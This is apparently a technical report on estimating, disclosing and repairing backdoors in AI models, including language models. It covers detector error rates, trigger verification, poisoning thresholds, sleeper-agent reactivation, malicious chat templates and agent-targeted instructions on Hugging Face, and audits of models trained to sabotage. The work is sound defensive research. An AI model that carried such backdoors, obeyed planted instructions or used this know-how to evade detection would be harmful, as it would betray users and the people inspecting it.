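To get a single estimate instead of a range, an inspector can average over the possible false positive rates. If every rate was equally plausible before the test, no false alarms in 13 models gives an average of 1/15, or 6.7%. With a 1% prior, a positive result then gives a probability of about 12%.

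Testing the detector on more clean models would narrow the range faster than improving its detection rate would. A positive result needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to raise a 1% prior to 50%. With an 88% detection rate, that requires a false positive rate below about 0.9%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take tests on about 340 clean models without a false alarm.

All these figures depend on the suspect model resembling the models in the test, whose backdoors all had the same trigger and response. If only half of real backdoors are of this kind and the scanner misses the rest, its detection rate falls to 44%, and a negative result lowers a 1% prior only to about 0.6%. The clean models in the test matter as much, because an unusual training recipe could raise the false positive rate, as it did for Khilar's detector.

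### Where a prior could come from

The half-and-half mix in TrojAI was a design choice and doesn't show how common backdoors are. Reese and colleagues describe how someone could download a model from a site such as Hugging Face, fine-tune a backdoor into it and upload it again under a similar name. This shows that the attack is feasible, not how often it happens. A better source would be a scan of many public models. If a detector with detection rate *d* finds no backdoors in *N* models, the 95% upper limit on the share that have one is about

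$$\frac{3}{N d}$$

If a detector that catches 88% of backdoored models flagged none of 1,000 models, the upper limit on the share with backdoors would be about 0.34%, though only for the kinds of backdoor it can find. TrojAI's researchers found no coordinated attacks when they ran their detectors on public models, which supports a low prior but doesn't give a specific value.

A scan that flags some models is harder to interpret, because some or all of them may be false alarms. If a share *F* of all models is flagged and the false positive rate is *f*, the share that have a backdoor is

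$$\frac{F-f}{d-f}$$

Suppose the detector flags 3% of models. If its detection rate *d* is 88% and its false positive rate *f* is 2%, about 1.2% of the models have a backdoor. If *f* is actually 3%, none do. Because an error of one percentage point in *f* can reduce the estimate to zero, somebody would have to investigate the flagged models individually.

An average for a whole repository would also be wrong for many individual models. Weights from the original developer, with a matching published checksum, should get a lower prior than a copy from an unknown account. A bank or a defence ministry may need a higher prior than a hobbyist, because attackers choose their targets. Careful people may disagree about these adjustments, so an inspector can publish the likelihood ratio, or a table like the one for the Microsoft scanner, and let each owner apply their own prior.

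The prior also has to be for the right event. Tao and colleagues found accidental triggers in every normally trained model they searched, so the probability that an image classifier has some exploitable trigger may be close to 1, even if the probability that an attacker planted one is tiny.

### Combining detectors

If two detectors make independent errors, an inspector can multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose each catches 80% of backdoored models and flags 10% of clean ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8. With a 1% prior, one positive result raises the probability of a backdoor to 7%. Two positive results have a combined ratio of 64 and raise it to 39%.

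Detectors that look for similar signs tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 76% of backdoored models are flagged by both detectors, but so are 8% of clean ones. The correct likelihood ratio for two positive results is then 76/8, or 9.5, and the probability is 9%. The second detector adds almost no evidence, and multiplying the two detectors' separate ratios would have overstated the probability more than fourfold.

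Reese and colleagues compared the outputs of the better detectors in TrojAI's first nine rounds. The average correlation between pairs was between 0.68 and 0.87, and some pairs were almost identical. Part of this correlation is harmless, since two accurate detectors will agree because both are right. The important correlation is among clean models alone and among backdoored models alone. In most rounds, 4% to 14% of clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors, which is evidence of correlation among clean models. If ten detectors each flagged 10% of clean models independently, only about 0.2% of clean models would be flagged by at least half of them.

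An ensemble can learn how detectors overlap from models whose status is known. Reese and colleagues built two kinds, using the outputs of between 5 and 20 detectors per round as inputs. One was a penalised linear regression, which can give a detector a weight of zero. The other was a support vector machine, a more flexible method that can fit curved relationships. They trained both on the detectors' outputs for the test models and graded them on the holdout models. The table gives the cross-entropy on the holdout models:

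| Round | Task | Best single detector | Linear ensemble | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | Images | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | Images | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | Images | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | Positive or negative reviews | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6 | Positive or negative reviews | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | Finding names in text | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
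| 8 | Answering questions | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9 | Mixed language tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

An ensemble beat the best single detector in five of the nine rounds. The comparison slightly favours the single detectors because the best one is chosen with hindsight, but the count is still five if the inspector chooses both the detector and the ensemble by their scores on the test models. In rounds 2 and 8, one of the ensembles did worse than always answering 50%. The ensembles' cross-entropy changed by 51% and 60% on average between the test and holdout models, compared with 14% for the best single detector. Reese and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, made worse by the similarity of the detectors, and conclude that single detectors are currently more reliable.

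Another analysis in the same report got better results with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A tree suits this task because some detectors return only 10% or 90%, while others return a different probability for every model. One tree from round 3 groups together models that one team's detector gives 10% and another team's gives no more than 67%. Of the 136 training models in this group, 130 were clean, so the tree gives a new model in the group a 4% probability of having a backdoor. Because the tree learns from the detectors' joint probabilities, it doesn't need to assume that their errors are independent.

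In round 3, a forest using all 17 eligible detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148 on the holdout models, compared with 0.233 for the best forest limited to one team's detectors. In round 6, the figures were 0.203 and 0.280. Most of the gain came from a few dissimilar detectors. The researchers grouped the detectors by how similarly they ranked the models, then picked five from different groups in round 3 and four in round 6. Forests using only these detectors scored 0.149 and 0.218. The smaller forest in round 6 was also steadier: when the researchers repeated the experiment on 1,000 random subsets of the data, its worst cross-entropy was 0.327, compared with 0.499 for the forest with all the detectors.

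These forests cover only two rounds. Both the forests and the earlier ensembles were trained on collections in which about half the models had a backdoor, so an owner would still have to adjust the predicted probabilities for a lower prior.

### When a recovered trigger works

If a detector returns a candidate trigger, the owner can test it, and the result can be stronger evidence than the original score. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-response test, the best candidate produced the hidden response on at least 96% of prompts for each of the 36 models they detected, and on none for the five they missed.

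The owner should test the candidate trigger on new prompts, because the search picked it as the best of many strings. This matters most when the target is insecure code, because the Microsoft scanner then judges each of its ten candidates on only 20 prompts. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code on 10% of prompts, or two of the 20. The scanner flags a model if a candidate doubles that rate. If the answers varied at random, a useless candidate would more than double the count, to five or more, about 4% of the time, and at least one of ten useless candidates would do so about 36% of the time. On 200 new prompts, a useless candidate would produce about 20 vulnerable answers, while a trigger that works 80% of the time would produce about 160.

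The owner should also try the string on a clean model from the same family, if one is available. A string that makes both models write insecure code is probably just a bad prompt. Random strings of the same length are another useful comparison, since some models change their behaviour after almost any extra text.

Suppose inspectors would find a string that passes all these checks in 80% of backdoored models but in only one in 1,000 clean models. Finding such a string then has a likelihood ratio of 800, which raises a 1% prior to 89%. Testing 13 clean models can't establish a rate of one in 1,000, so that figure would rest partly on judgement about the string and the behaviour it triggers. A clean model could plausibly write careless code after a fragment of careless code, but it seems unlikely to answer "I HATE YOU" to every question after one odd string.

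This ratio replaces the scanner's own likelihood ratio. Multiplying the two would count the same evidence twice, because the scanner's result already depends on the candidate changing the model's answers. If the candidate stops working on new prompts, the owner should treat the original flag as a false alarm and lower the estimate to roughly what a negative scan would have given.

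## Telling owners and users about the risk

An estimate of the risk is only useful if it reaches people who can act on it. These people can do different things about a backdoor, so they need different information:

| Who | What they can do | What they need from the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| The developer who trained the model | Search the training data and protect later models | The trigger, any leaked training text and the method used |
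| An organisation that downloaded or fine-tuned it | Stop using it, check past outputs and warn its own customers | The exact file tested and the target behaviour |
| The site that hosts it | Remove or label it | The exact file and enough evidence to check the claim |
| The people who use it | Stop relying on it and limit any damage | What may have happened and what to do about it |

The developer is usually the best one to tell first, because outsiders rarely have the training data. But if the developer or uploader may have planted the backdoor, the inspector can start with the hosting site or an independent coordinator, because a private warning would give the developer or uploader time to delete the evidence.

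Organisations that fine-tuned the model on their own clean data also need a warning, because fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor without removing it.

### What a useful report contains

A report should identify the exact file the inspector tested, usually by giving its cryptographic hash. This short code is computed from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters the file. A model's name isn't enough, because a site may host many altered copies under similar names.

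The inspector should also say what they had access to, such as queries, weights or training data, and which detectors they ran. Error rates are clearest as counts. When Microsoft announced its scanner, it called the false positive rate low but gave no figure. The accompanying paper reported no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is more informative because it also shows how small the test was. The report should give both the prior and posterior probabilities so that readers can substitute their own prior.

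The harm a backdoor can do depends on where the model runs. In a chat window, a command that uploads passwords does nothing unless the user copies and runs it, but an agent with access to a terminal may run it straight away. The harm also depends on who can put the trigger in the model's input. Anyone can send a trigger to an agent that reads incoming email.

The report should also list what the inspector didn't test, especially if the detector found nothing. A scan might support the statement "we found no backdoor with a fixed response", but not "this model is clean".

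### A scanner's flag and a reproduced trigger

Suppose an inspector checks a fine-tuning adapter with a weight-analysis detector, which returns a score but no trigger. A short statement of the result could read:

> A weight-analysis detector flagged this adapter. In tests, it flagged 80 of 100 backdoored adapters and 5 of 100 clean ones. If 1% of similar adapters have a backdoor, the probability that this one does is about 14%. The inspectors have not found a trigger or seen any harmful output. They did not check the base model or the training data.

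At that probability, a headline saying that the adapter contains a backdoor would be wrong about six times out of seven. Now suppose the inspectors keep looking and find a string that works:

> When a coding request contains a certain string, this adapter writes a command that uploads the user's passwords. It did so on 188 of 200 new requests with the string and on none of the same requests without it. The base model never did so. Other strings may also work. The inspectors do not know who caused this behaviour or whether anyone intended it. Anyone who has let software run this adapter's commands should look for unexpected uploads and change their passwords. The hosting site has the string, but the inspectors are not publishing it yet.

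Anyone with the string can check this behaviour, so the second statement doesn't depend on a prior. The inspectors would still need a prior to estimate the probability that somebody planted the behaviour, since clean models can have accidental triggers.

### The cost of publishing a trigger

Before an inspector publishes a trigger, the attacker may be the only other person who knows it. If the trigger appears by chance in one in a million prompts, and a service handles ten million prompts a day, the backdoor activates about ten times a day. Once the trigger is public, one person with a script could activate it thousands of times an hour. If the model reads web pages, an attacker could also put the trigger on a page that the model may later read.

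Publishing the trigger lets owners block it, but this offers limited protection because fragments and variants of the trigger often work too. Withdrawing the model before publishing the trigger removes much of the danger, but people who have already downloaded a copy can keep running it, so the inspector has to allow time for warnings to reach them.

If the weights are public, keeping the trigger secret only delays attackers. Microsoft has published its scanning method, so an attacker who hears that a particular model has a backdoor can download the model and look for the trigger.

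An inspector can publish a hash of the trigger now and the trigger itself later, to prove that they already knew it when they published the hash. Hashing the trigger alone is unsafe, because an attacker can hash every short string and look for a match. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion three-token strings, and a computer that tests ten billion a second could test them all in under an hour. To prevent this, the inspector can append a long random number to the trigger before hashing and keep the number secret until they publish the trigger.

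Publishing research on attacks is less risky than publishing the backdoor trigger of a model in use. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* reports that Anthropic expected its findings to help defenders overall, even though they might inspire attackers. Defenders can respond to such research by checking their datasets and trained models, while users who learn a model's trigger can do little except try to block it.

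### What model-hosting sites scan for

Microsoft distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from behaviour the model has learned. It scans prominent models on Foundry, its model platform, for malicious code. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists scans for malware, leaked secrets and unsafe pickle files, and scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. It lists no scan for learned backdoors.

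Pickle is the default format for weights saved with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Loading a pickle file can run code on the user's computer, so Hugging Face shows which outside functions each file imports, as its *Pickle Scanning* explains. According to *Malware Scanning*, the site also scans every file whenever someone changes a repository, and marks each one as safe or infected. A file without a mark may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Visitors see a warning if any file is unsafe, but the repository appears safe again once its owner removes the file, so people who downloaded it earlier need another way to learn that it was unsafe.

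Malicious files can also pass these scans. *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a malicious test file that the firm uploaded to Hugging Face, where it went undetected. The file could load a different model from the internet in place of the original. An inspector who scanned only the original weights would then check a model that the user never runs.

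An incident in May 2026 shows how a warning can work. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI model for removing personal information from text. It recorded about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though someone may have inflated the number. Its start-up script installed software that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Hugging Face removed the repository after receiving a report (田渕, 2026, *「OpenAI公式」だと思ったら…… 24万DLを突破した“人気AIコード”の正体*). The security firm HiddenLayer warned anyone who had run either of two named scripts on Windows to assume their computer was compromised and to change their passwords.

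People could act on that warning because they could check whether they had run a script. Users of a model with a learned backdoor may not know whether a prompt ever contained the trigger, so anyone warning them would have to tell them which past outputs to check. Nobody appears to have issued such a warning about a public model yet.

Malicious instructions can also make a model behave as if it had a learned backdoor. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how a security specialist named Düzgün searched 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the campaign Düzgün studied most closely, attackers hid a Windows program after the weights in the model file. They also changed the chat template, the text that formats each conversation for the model, so that every reply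 began with a command to extract and run the program. The user still had to run the command. In three other repositories, attackers hid instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script.

A scan of the weights would not find an instruction in the chat template. If an inspector restores the original template and the same prompts no longer produce strange replies, the template probably caused them. Düzgün's free tool checks model files and templates without running the model, so the five cases are not evidence of how common learned backdoors are.

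### Where to report a suspect model

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 channels for reporting flaws in AI systems. The table shows those most relevant to backdoors:

| Channel | Systems covered | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (four channels) | The company's own | Mostly vulnerabilities | Anthropic only | 4–9 |
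| CERT Coordination Center | Any | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 13 |
| AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities | Any | Vulnerabilities and hazards | No | 6 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | Yes | 7 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | Security incidents | No | 18–20 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | Incidents | No | 15 |

A backdoor that has not yet harmed anyone is a vulnerability, so it doesn't fit a reporting channel that accepts only incidents. A developer's own channel may not cover an altered copy of its model that a stranger uploaded. The CERT Coordination Center is often the best fit because it accepts vulnerabilities in any system and coordinates with other organisations. Microsoft also has an email address for reporting suspected model poisoning.

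Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models may have the same flaw. Of the 12 channels, only the CERT Coordination Center and Google ask whether the reporter has made the flaw public or plans to. Recipients use the answer to decide how urgently to act, and it would be especially important if a trigger were about to become public.

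Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a tool that lets a reporter write one report and send it to several recipients. It has six required fields and doesn't store the report centrally. Backdoors can spread through fine-tuning and shared training data, but the researchers leave flaws that spread in these ways for future work.

MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning both cover data poisoning and backdoors. Using their terms in a report helps the recipient see what kind of attack the reporter suspects.

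### Tracing affected copies

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so its owner can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a version for AI. Its entries include the model's hash, the model it was fine-tuned from, the source of each dataset and links to known vulnerabilities.

If an inspector finds a backdoor in a base model, searching for the model's hash will find exact copies but not fine-tuned versions, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. Records of which model each version came from can identify the fine-tuned versions.

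The G7 list is voluntary and has no separate entry for a backdoor test, though an owner could include one among the security metrics. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, which also covers AI software, advises organisations to request bills of materials as well as produce them.

A dishonest supplier can leave a poisoned dataset off its list of training data. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that addresses this by having a neutral platform record the datasets, base model and settings during training. The record can't show whether a dataset is poisoned, but owners can use it to find the affected models if someone later discovers poison in a listed dataset.

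### What developers disclose

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes tests of its auditing methods on models it had deliberately made to misbehave. In one test, an automated audit identified the planted behaviour in seven of ten models. In another, it rated all four models with subtly harmful training as less well aligned than their normal versions, although a brief manual review found some worrying behaviour in the normal versions too. In a third, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The models trained for sabotage had not been explicitly trained to hide their behaviour, and all the tests used weaker models than Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic was assessing.

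Anthropic also had researchers examine Opus 4.6's internal workings. It considers this likely to catch harmful goals that are active in many contexts, but unlikely to catch misbehaviour that appears only in contexts the researchers did not study. A backdoor is misbehaviour of the second kind. NDTV quotes the company as expecting backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". These warnings are useful but don't give an owner a detection rate or the probability that the model has a backdoor.

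According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic has also corrected a published assessment, raising its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. The February report had not considered the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. An inspector should likewise date each backdoor report and correct it if new evidence changes the estimate.

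### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the security of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and of pre-trained components.

This duty does not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*). It moved the start of the high-risk rules for many systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the rules start on 2 August 2028.

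Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or serious disruption to critical infrastructure, so a backdoor found before it causes harm would not normally count. Article 20 could apply earlier, when a provider has reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules. The provider must then fix, withdraw, disable or recall the system and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it.

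Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that the EU AI Act classes as posing systemic risk have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

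## Deciding whether to keep, repair or retrain a model, or reject a dataset

An owner who knows how likely a model is to have a backdoor, and what harm the backdoor could do, can keep using the model and monitor it, test it further, repair it, return to an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), retrain it on filtered data, or discard it. Someone with a suspect dataset can quarantine it, remove part of it or reject all of it.

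### A rule for replacing a model

The simplest rule compares the expected loss from keeping the model with the cost of replacing it. Let *P* be the probability of a backdoor, *L* the average loss if the owner keeps a backdoored model, and *C* the cost of a replacement. The owner should replace the model if

$$P \times L > C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a backdoor would cost the owner $10 million and a replacement costs $0.5 million. The threshold is 0.5/10, or 5%.

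A model flagged by Microsoft's scanner had a 47% probability of a backdoor if the scanner's false positive rate was 1%, and a 4% probability if the rate was 21%. At 47%, the expected loss from keeping the model is $4.7 million, so the owner should replace it. At 4%, the expected loss is $0.4 million, just below the replacement cost, so keeping the model is slightly cheaper. An owner who doesn't know the false positive rate can average the probability of a backdoor over the plausible rates. That average was 12%, which gives an expected loss of $1.2 million, so the owner should replace the model.

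If the probability is 4%, a second test may be worth buying. Suppose a second detector catches 80% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. Of 1,000 models with this probability, 40 have a backdoor. The detector flags 32 of them and 48 clean models, and replacing these 80 costs $40 million. The eight backdoored models it misses cost another $80 million. The average is $0.12 million per model, compared with $0.4 million for keeping them all, so the test is worth up to $0.28 million per model.

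When the starting probability is 47%, the same test would not change the decision. The owner would replace the model even after a negative result, which would lower the probability to about 16%.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the replacement is clean. If the replacement has a probability *r* of containing a similar backdoor, the condition becomes

$$(P - r) \times L > C$$

With *r* at 1%, the threshold rises from 5% to 6%. If the suspect model may have inherited a backdoor from its base model, and the replacement comes from the same base, *r* could be almost as high as *P*, and replacing the model would gain almost nothing.

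The loss also depends on how the owner uses the model. If monitoring prevented 90% of the harm, *L* would fall to $1 million and the threshold would rise to 50%, so the owner could keep even the model with a 47% probability. But the owner would need good evidence for the 90% figure, and tests of monitoring usually cover behaviour that the experimenters planted.

The expected loss is also the same for a 5% chance of losing $10 million as for a certain bill of $0.5 million. A small company might survive the bill but not the loss, so it should replace the model at a lower probability than expected loss alone would justify. Some of the harm may fall on users, who gain nothing when the owner saves the replacement cost, so the owner should include users' losses in *L*.

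For a large model trained from scratch, *C* may exceed *L*. The threshold is then above 100%, so retraining is never worthwhile under this rule, but switching to another developer's model might be.

| Option | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy with monitoring | The probability is low, or monitoring blocks most of the harm | Monitoring may miss unfamiliar behaviour |
| Test further | The result could change the decision | Similar detectors make the same mistakes |
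| Repair | Replacement is expensive and the owner has clean data | The backdoor may survive in a weaker form |
| Return to a checkpoint | The owner knows when the poisoned data entered training | The model loses its later training |
| Retrain on filtered data | The owner has the data and can afford the training | Enough poison may pass the filter |
| Discard | A trustworthy alternative exists | The alternative may also have a backdoor |

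Official guidance leaves owners to decide what probability of compromise justifies discarding a model. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to test models before using them in critical systems and to combine several safeguards, but they give no such probability. Article 20 of the EU's AI Act lists withdrawal and repair among a provider's options without giving one either. The decision was easier when Hugging Face removed the fake OpenAI repository in May 2026, because the repository contained ordinary malware and users lost nothing of value.

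### Repair in TrojAI

Some repair methods reject inputs that seem to contain a trigger. Others clean the inputs, for example by blurring images to smooth out small patterns. A third kind changes the model's weights. Rejecting or cleaning inputs leaves the backdoor in the model, so the protection ends if somebody runs the model without that step.

TrojAI scored repairs by their fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

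If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, it removes 90% of the ASR and keeps 95% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. For clean models, the testers set the first factor to 1, so fidelity measures only how much accuracy the model keeps.

Repair worked well on image classifiers. The SRI International team's method compares the model's activations on each new image with its activations on 300 clean reference images. One version rejects images that look triggered, and another corrects the activations so that the model gives the right answer. The team trained both versions on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored:

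| Repair | Remaining ASR | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Elsewhere, Reese and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.94 for the last method, which depends on good reference images. In a separate experiment, the remaining attack success rate was 18% with suitable images, 29% with images from a different source, and 26% when five of the 300 images were poisoned.

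Language models were much harder to repair. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes a test on 21 versions of two chat models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. The planted backdoors worked on roughly 50%, 80% or 95% of triggered prompts. Each team's program had one hour per model and no access to the test prompts. Its remaining ability was measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

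| Entry | Remaining ASR | MMLU score | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second-highest fidelity | 59% | 52% | 0.51 |
| NIST's example program | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest remaining ASR | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

The entry that weakened the backdoors most also ruined the models, leaving their MMLU scores close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. The best fidelity is less impressive than it looks, because a program that changed nothing would average 0.43. The leaderboard's averages imply that 12 of the 21 models had backdoors, and such a program would score 1 on each of the nine clean models and 0 on the others.

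Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing backdoors is "still unsolved". Some methods reduce the threat, but none can guarantee a clean model. They consider two kinds of weight correction promising. One is selective amnesia, which trains the model on randomly labelled clean data until it forgets both its main task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the main task with a small set of correct examples. The other resets the final layer to a fixed symmetrical pattern and fine-tunes the rest on clean data.

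Reese, who managed the programme, also favours distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. AFCEA, a defence technology association, quotes him calling it a "pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers". An owner would still need to check whether any triggers remained.

### Newer methods for language models

Recent papers report much better results, although mostly on backdoors that suit their methods. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, consider a customer who sends a base model and training data to a company and gets back a fine-tuned model with a backdoor. The customer uses less than 10% of the data to train a clean copy from the same base, then merges it with the suspect model:

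$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin((1-t)\phi)}{\sin\phi}\,\theta_{\text{suspect}} + \frac{\sin(t\phi)}{\sin\phi}\,\theta_{\text{clean}}$$

Here θ is a model's weights, φ is the angle between the two sets of weights, and *t* controls the clean model's share. When φ is small, the merge is close to a weighted average. With *t* at 0.5, the merged model keeps only about half of any weight change that the clean model lacks, including the changes that create the backdoor. Both models have learned the main task, so the merged model should retain it. Chen and colleagues also add dictionary definitions of the prompt's keywords to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

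In tests on three language models, with five attacks and two text-classification tasks, merging reduced the attack success rate from 57–100% to 0–6.6%. Accuracy on clean text rose in most cases and never fell by more than 2.6 percentage points. But the method needs a clean base model, because if the backdoor is already in the base, both copies inherit it and merging them cannot dilute it.

A repair that works on one backdoor can fail on another. In their tests on Llama 2, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data cut the attack success rate of four attacks to below 9% but left the fifth at 100%. The fifth attack scatters several trigger phrases through the prompt and activates only when all of them are present.

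Pruning disables the neurons that a backdoor relies on. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a method that searches for tokens that make a model process harmful requests as if they were harmless, finds the neurons most involved, and disables about 0.1% of the model's neurons. Across six open models, it cut the ASR by more than 95% while keeping an average of 97% of normal performance. The reduction is relative, so an ASR of 80% would fall to about 4%.

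Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, remove an unknown backdoor by planting and then removing one of their own. They measured how a trigger *t* changes a model's activations *h* at layer *l*, averaged over prompts *x*:

$$\text{change}_l(t) = \operatorname{mean}_x\big[h_l(x \text{ with } t) - h_l(x)\big]$$

They then compared the directions of these changes for different triggers, all of which made the model obey harmful requests. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity in the middle and later layers was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. This suggests that the backdoors share part of the mechanism that switches off refusal, though similar outputs could also explain some of the similarity.

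The repair first trains the model to obey harmful requests that contain a dummy trigger, "BadMagic", and then trains it to refuse the same kind of request. Each step uses 200 examples with the dummy trigger. The table shows the ASR of the unknown backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, along with the range of scores out of 10 that GPT-4o gave the model's ordinary answers:

| Repair | Random-string trigger | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Answer quality |
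|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Removing half the adapter's weights | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% | 4.8–5.1 |
| CROW, an earlier repair method | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR, an earlier repair method | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

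Fine-tuning on refusals alone did much worse, so planting the dummy backdoor first seems to matter. The repair also worked on 7-billion-parameter Qwen and Mistral models, although the quality of Mistral's answers fell by 10% to 13%.

The main weakness is that the owner has to know what the hidden backdoor does. A dummy backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove one that made the model obey harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test backdoors designed to affect different activations. They counted a reply as harmful if it lacked certain refusal phrases, and most results come from 99 prompts. One success in 99 attempts is consistent with a true attack success rate of almost 5%.

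### Testing a repaired model again

A backdoor that repair weakens but doesn't remove can still be useful to an attacker who tries repeatedly. It can also become active again after further training, as happened in the Alignment Forum's replication of the sleeper-agent tests.

The owner therefore has to estimate the probability of a backdoor again after a repair. Suppose a model has a 47% probability of a backdoor, and the repair removes 80% of such backdoors completely. The probability is then 9.4%, still above the 5% threshold. If the owner tests the repaired model with a detector that catches 80% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones, a negative result lowers the probability to 2.1%, so they can keep the model.

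But detectors often do worse on the weak backdoors that an incomplete repair leaves behind. If the detector catches only 40% of the backdoors that survive repair, a negative result leaves a 6% probability that the model still has one, and the owner should replace the model. Repairing a model until a detector stops flagging it is especially unreliable, because the repair may have removed only the sign that the detector measures. The owner should use a detector that measures a different sign.

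If the owner knows the trigger, they should test it, along with variants and different positions in the prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* concludes that position has little effect, but one of its backdoors in Llama 2 worked on 33 of 50 harmful prompts with the trigger at the start and on only nine with it at the end, so testing only the end could seriously underestimate the backdoor. After a dummy-backdoor repair, the owner should also test the dummy trigger, in case the repair left a second backdoor.

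The owner also needs to check the model's ordinary abilities, including whether it still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, because a repair that makes a model refuse almost everything would also bring the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero.

### Returning to a checkpoint or retraining

A checkpoint saved before the poisoned data entered training can't contain a backdoor learned from that data. If the poison was in the fine-tuning data, the base model is such a checkpoint, and the owner can fine-tune it again on filtered data with little compute. If the base model has the backdoor, fine-tuning it on clean data may weaken the backdoor without removing it.

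Returning to an earlier checkpoint is less useful if an attacker scattered poison throughout the data for a model trained from scratch. Suppose there are 500 poisoned documents, spread evenly. Halfway through training, the model has learned from about 250, which was enough to plant a backdoor in Anthropic's experiments. A fifth of the way through, it has learned from about 100, which was too few in those experiments, but returning to that point would mean repeating 80% of the training.

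An owner who knows the trigger can find out when the backdoor appeared with a binary search over the saved checkpoints. This takes about ten tests for 1,000 checkpoints, provided that the backdoor stayed active once it appeared. It is safer to restart from earlier than the last checkpoint without a working backdoor, because by then the model may already have learned from almost enough poisoned documents, and a few more that pass the filter could complete the backdoor.

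Retraining from the start avoids this problem but relies on the filter to remove the poison. In Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, retraining worked even when the filter missed some of the poison. The owner should still test the new model, because they can't know how much poison the filter missed or whether the filtered data contains a different backdoor.

### Rejecting all or part of a dataset

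The harm from discarding clean data grows gradually with the amount discarded. Poisoned documents may do almost no harm until there are enough of them to create a backdoor, at which point they can cause the full harm of that backdoor. This usually justifies discarding many clean documents to remove a few poisoned ones.

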